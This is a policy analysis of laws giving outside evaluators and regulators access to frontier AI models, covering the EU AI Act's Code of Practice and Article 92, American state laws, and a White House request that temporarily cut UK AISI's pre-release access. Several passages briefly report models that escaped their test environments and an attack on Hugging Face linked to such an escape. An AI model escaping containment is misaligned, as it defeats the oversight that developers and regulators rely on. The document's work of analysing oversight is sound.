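Developers could have refused almost all the access that outside evaluators have had so far. A law can require a developer to hire an evaluator, require it to give the evaluator adequate access, or let a regulator inspect the model. A hiring requirement alone may leave the evaluator with little more access than a customer has. Inspection by a regulator works even when the developer would rather not have an evaluator. The European Union has rules of all three kinds, and the American states have much less.

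### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose a "systemic risk", such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter expected the duties to cover only five to 15 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

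Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks before release, with two exceptions.

One exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that it scores no more than negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption would suit a release like GPT-4.1, which OpenAI said was not a frontier model. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment.

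The other exemption is for a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so some exemption like this is probably necessary. However, a developer could arguably still claim it if an evaluator turned the work down because of the developer's own terms, such as a veto over publication.

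When a signatory hires evaluators, it must give them "adequate access" to the model. The Code's examples include access to the chain of thought, activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model, but signatories need to provide these only "as appropriate". They must also give evaluators relevant information, computing power, engineering support and enough time.

An earlier draft apparently went further, requiring developers to give evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers gave selected assessors access under strict conditions. The final provisions on evaluators use "adequate" instead, though the submission may not be the reason.

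The Code also requires access after a model's release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for judging applications. OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing included no way to apply, so this requirement could be a change for the biologist who wants to test a claim about weapons.

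These evaluators also get something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A signatory may not take legal or technical action against them in retaliation for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. The signatory can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

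Signatories must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, what access their evaluators received, or have the evaluators do so directly. If they used no outside evaluator, they must explain which exemption applied. The AI Office should therefore have a much better record of delivered access than the public has.

### The Commission's own power to inspect

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model without relying on an evaluator the developer chose. The office can do this if the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Each demand for access must include the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

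The Act mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. Its access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The regulation allows more access than METR has at Anthropic, which generally withholds its models' architecture.

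The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. AVERI and Google needed encrypted hardware to keep AVERI's questions from Google. The Commission can legally require similar secrecy, but it would have to trust the developer to comply.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing access.

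Before August, the Commission had to wait for developers to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered model security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

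On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. The companies had answered its August questions, which covered their use of outside testers, and the AI Office was analysing the answers.

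*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting questions to the two companies on 24 November, and there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92. The Act expects the Commission to try documents first when it checks compliance, so this is hardly a failure after less than four months. But it means nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows how well the power works.

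It is also unclear how early the Commission can use it. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

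Under that reading, the Commission could investigate an escape but might be unable to inspect a model still in the laboratory. Stan, by contrast, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A court may have to settle the difference, which matters because some of the most serious claims concern models that companies use only internally.

### What American states require

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) describes the sponsors' own laws in New York, Illinois and California as the three strongest that American states have enacted. The Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes furthest on outside checks. MINT Research reports that, from 1 January 2028, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent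 audit every year and publish a summary.

The audit covers only compliance, which is narrower than safety. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every biological test it had promised without asking whether the tests were any good. The audit's value will also depend on how much the auditor can see. Carly Tryens of AVERI, which endorsed the bill, argues that rules of this kind require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to be more ambitious in requiring deep access.

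The Illinois law also has the company commission its own auditor. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common industry fund, and Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a rule under which companies pay auditors but don't select them. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts credits for using their models.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but proving a statement false may require access that the law doesn't provide. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

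Two other Californian proposals, both introduced in 2025, dealt with who does the checking. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. A register would make it easier to identify auditors with a conflict of interest, but it would not require developers to give auditors access.

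| Law | Must the developer hire an outside evaluator? | Must it give that evaluator adequate access? | Can a regulator inspect the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exemptions | Yes for signatories | Yes, under Article 92 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Unclear | No such power known |
| California SB 53 | No, but it must disclose how far evaluators took part | No | No |
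| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No such power known |

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures such as the White House Accord. In October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Such reports could reveal failures but would not let anyone examine a model.

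In September 2026, Bores and colleagues, who sponsored the state laws, called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for slowing development that third parties could verify independently. They said this would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### Government testers without legal powers

CAISI and UK AISI rely on voluntary agreements, so neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. Yet they have often had better access than regulators backed by law. By May 2026, UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview directly, while European authorities knew very little about it.

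UK AISI's technical reputation probably explains much of this. Developers get useful results from skilled testers, and a tester that cannot fine them is less of a threat. The EU Code's drafters pointed to UK AISI as a model for recruitment because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying far more than government usually does.

### The block on UK AISI

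In September 2026, UK AISI's access turned out to depend on the American government as well as on the developers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

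The apparent reason emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

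The security argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems before anyone fixes them. But it is a better argument for a short delay for models with strong hacking abilities than for a rule covering every new model. British officials quoted in the Financial Times suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

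No public account gives the date when the White House first made the request. The American official called it "our policy with every new frontier model", but UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began two days after Mythos 5.1's. Either the policy was newer than the official implied or the government did not apply it to every model.

The evidence also differs between models:

- Claude Mythos 5.1 is the one clear case of lost access. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. This makes a link to the request likely, though Anthropic declined to comment.
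- Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September, and reports suggested that the request covered them. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld them.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. If the request first took effect when Mythos 5.1 was withheld, the block lasted about six weeks. UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least OpenAI continued to cooperate.

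Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped to secure the change. Asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was right to be cautious, because the White House had needed only to ask, and UK AISI had no legal right to invoke in response.

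### Would a law end the dependence on goodwill?

The block is a good argument for putting access into law. A legal duty would at least make a refusal visible and give it consequences. Two days after the reversal, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called more broadly for independent oversight of AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA reports that the scientists, who made the call in an open letter, consider voluntary commitments insufficient.

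A law requiring access would not remove political pressure. If the White House asked OpenAI to withhold a model from the European Commission, OpenAI would have to choose between a European fine and angering its own government. It might decide not to release the model in Europe. Such a law therefore protects access best in a market that the developer is unwilling to leave.

The vagueness of the EU's terms is a more immediate problem. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, and they match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On that reading, a developer that only lets outsiders put questions to its model and one that gives them access to the model's internals could both claim to comply.

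The Code's clearest number, 20 business days, is only an example. METR had half that long with Claude Opus 5.5, but that alone doesn't show a breach, because Anthropic could reply that METR ran only a few tasks or that another evaluator had longer.

Flexible wording is defensible because a fixed list written in early 2023 might have left out the raw chain of thought, which evaluators now consider essential, and developers would have had little reason to go beyond the list. The Code also directs signatories to interpret its terms in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But flexible wording works only if someone with authority decides what it means in particular cases. Until the AI Office does so, developers will mostly decide for themselves.

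The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit. Three outside researchers spent six days on the Hugging Face attack alone, so the unit could probably investigate only a few models in depth each year.

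Hiring outside experts will help the Commission less than it might. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against bias, but it could count against the people who know these systems best. METR and Apollo Research, for example, aren't disqualified by the rule, but both signed contracts with OpenAI in November 2026.

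The same shortage will affect Illinois from 2028, when every large developer must find an auditor each year. If there are too few specialists, much of the work may go to general consultancies, which would raise the same concern about business ties as Accenture's work for Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by funding training and independent evaluators before the requirement takes effect.

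Clearer terms would take less time. The AI Office already has the companies' answers about how they use outside testers. If it published examples of access it considered inadequate, with trade secrets removed, evaluators could cite them when they next negotiate access.
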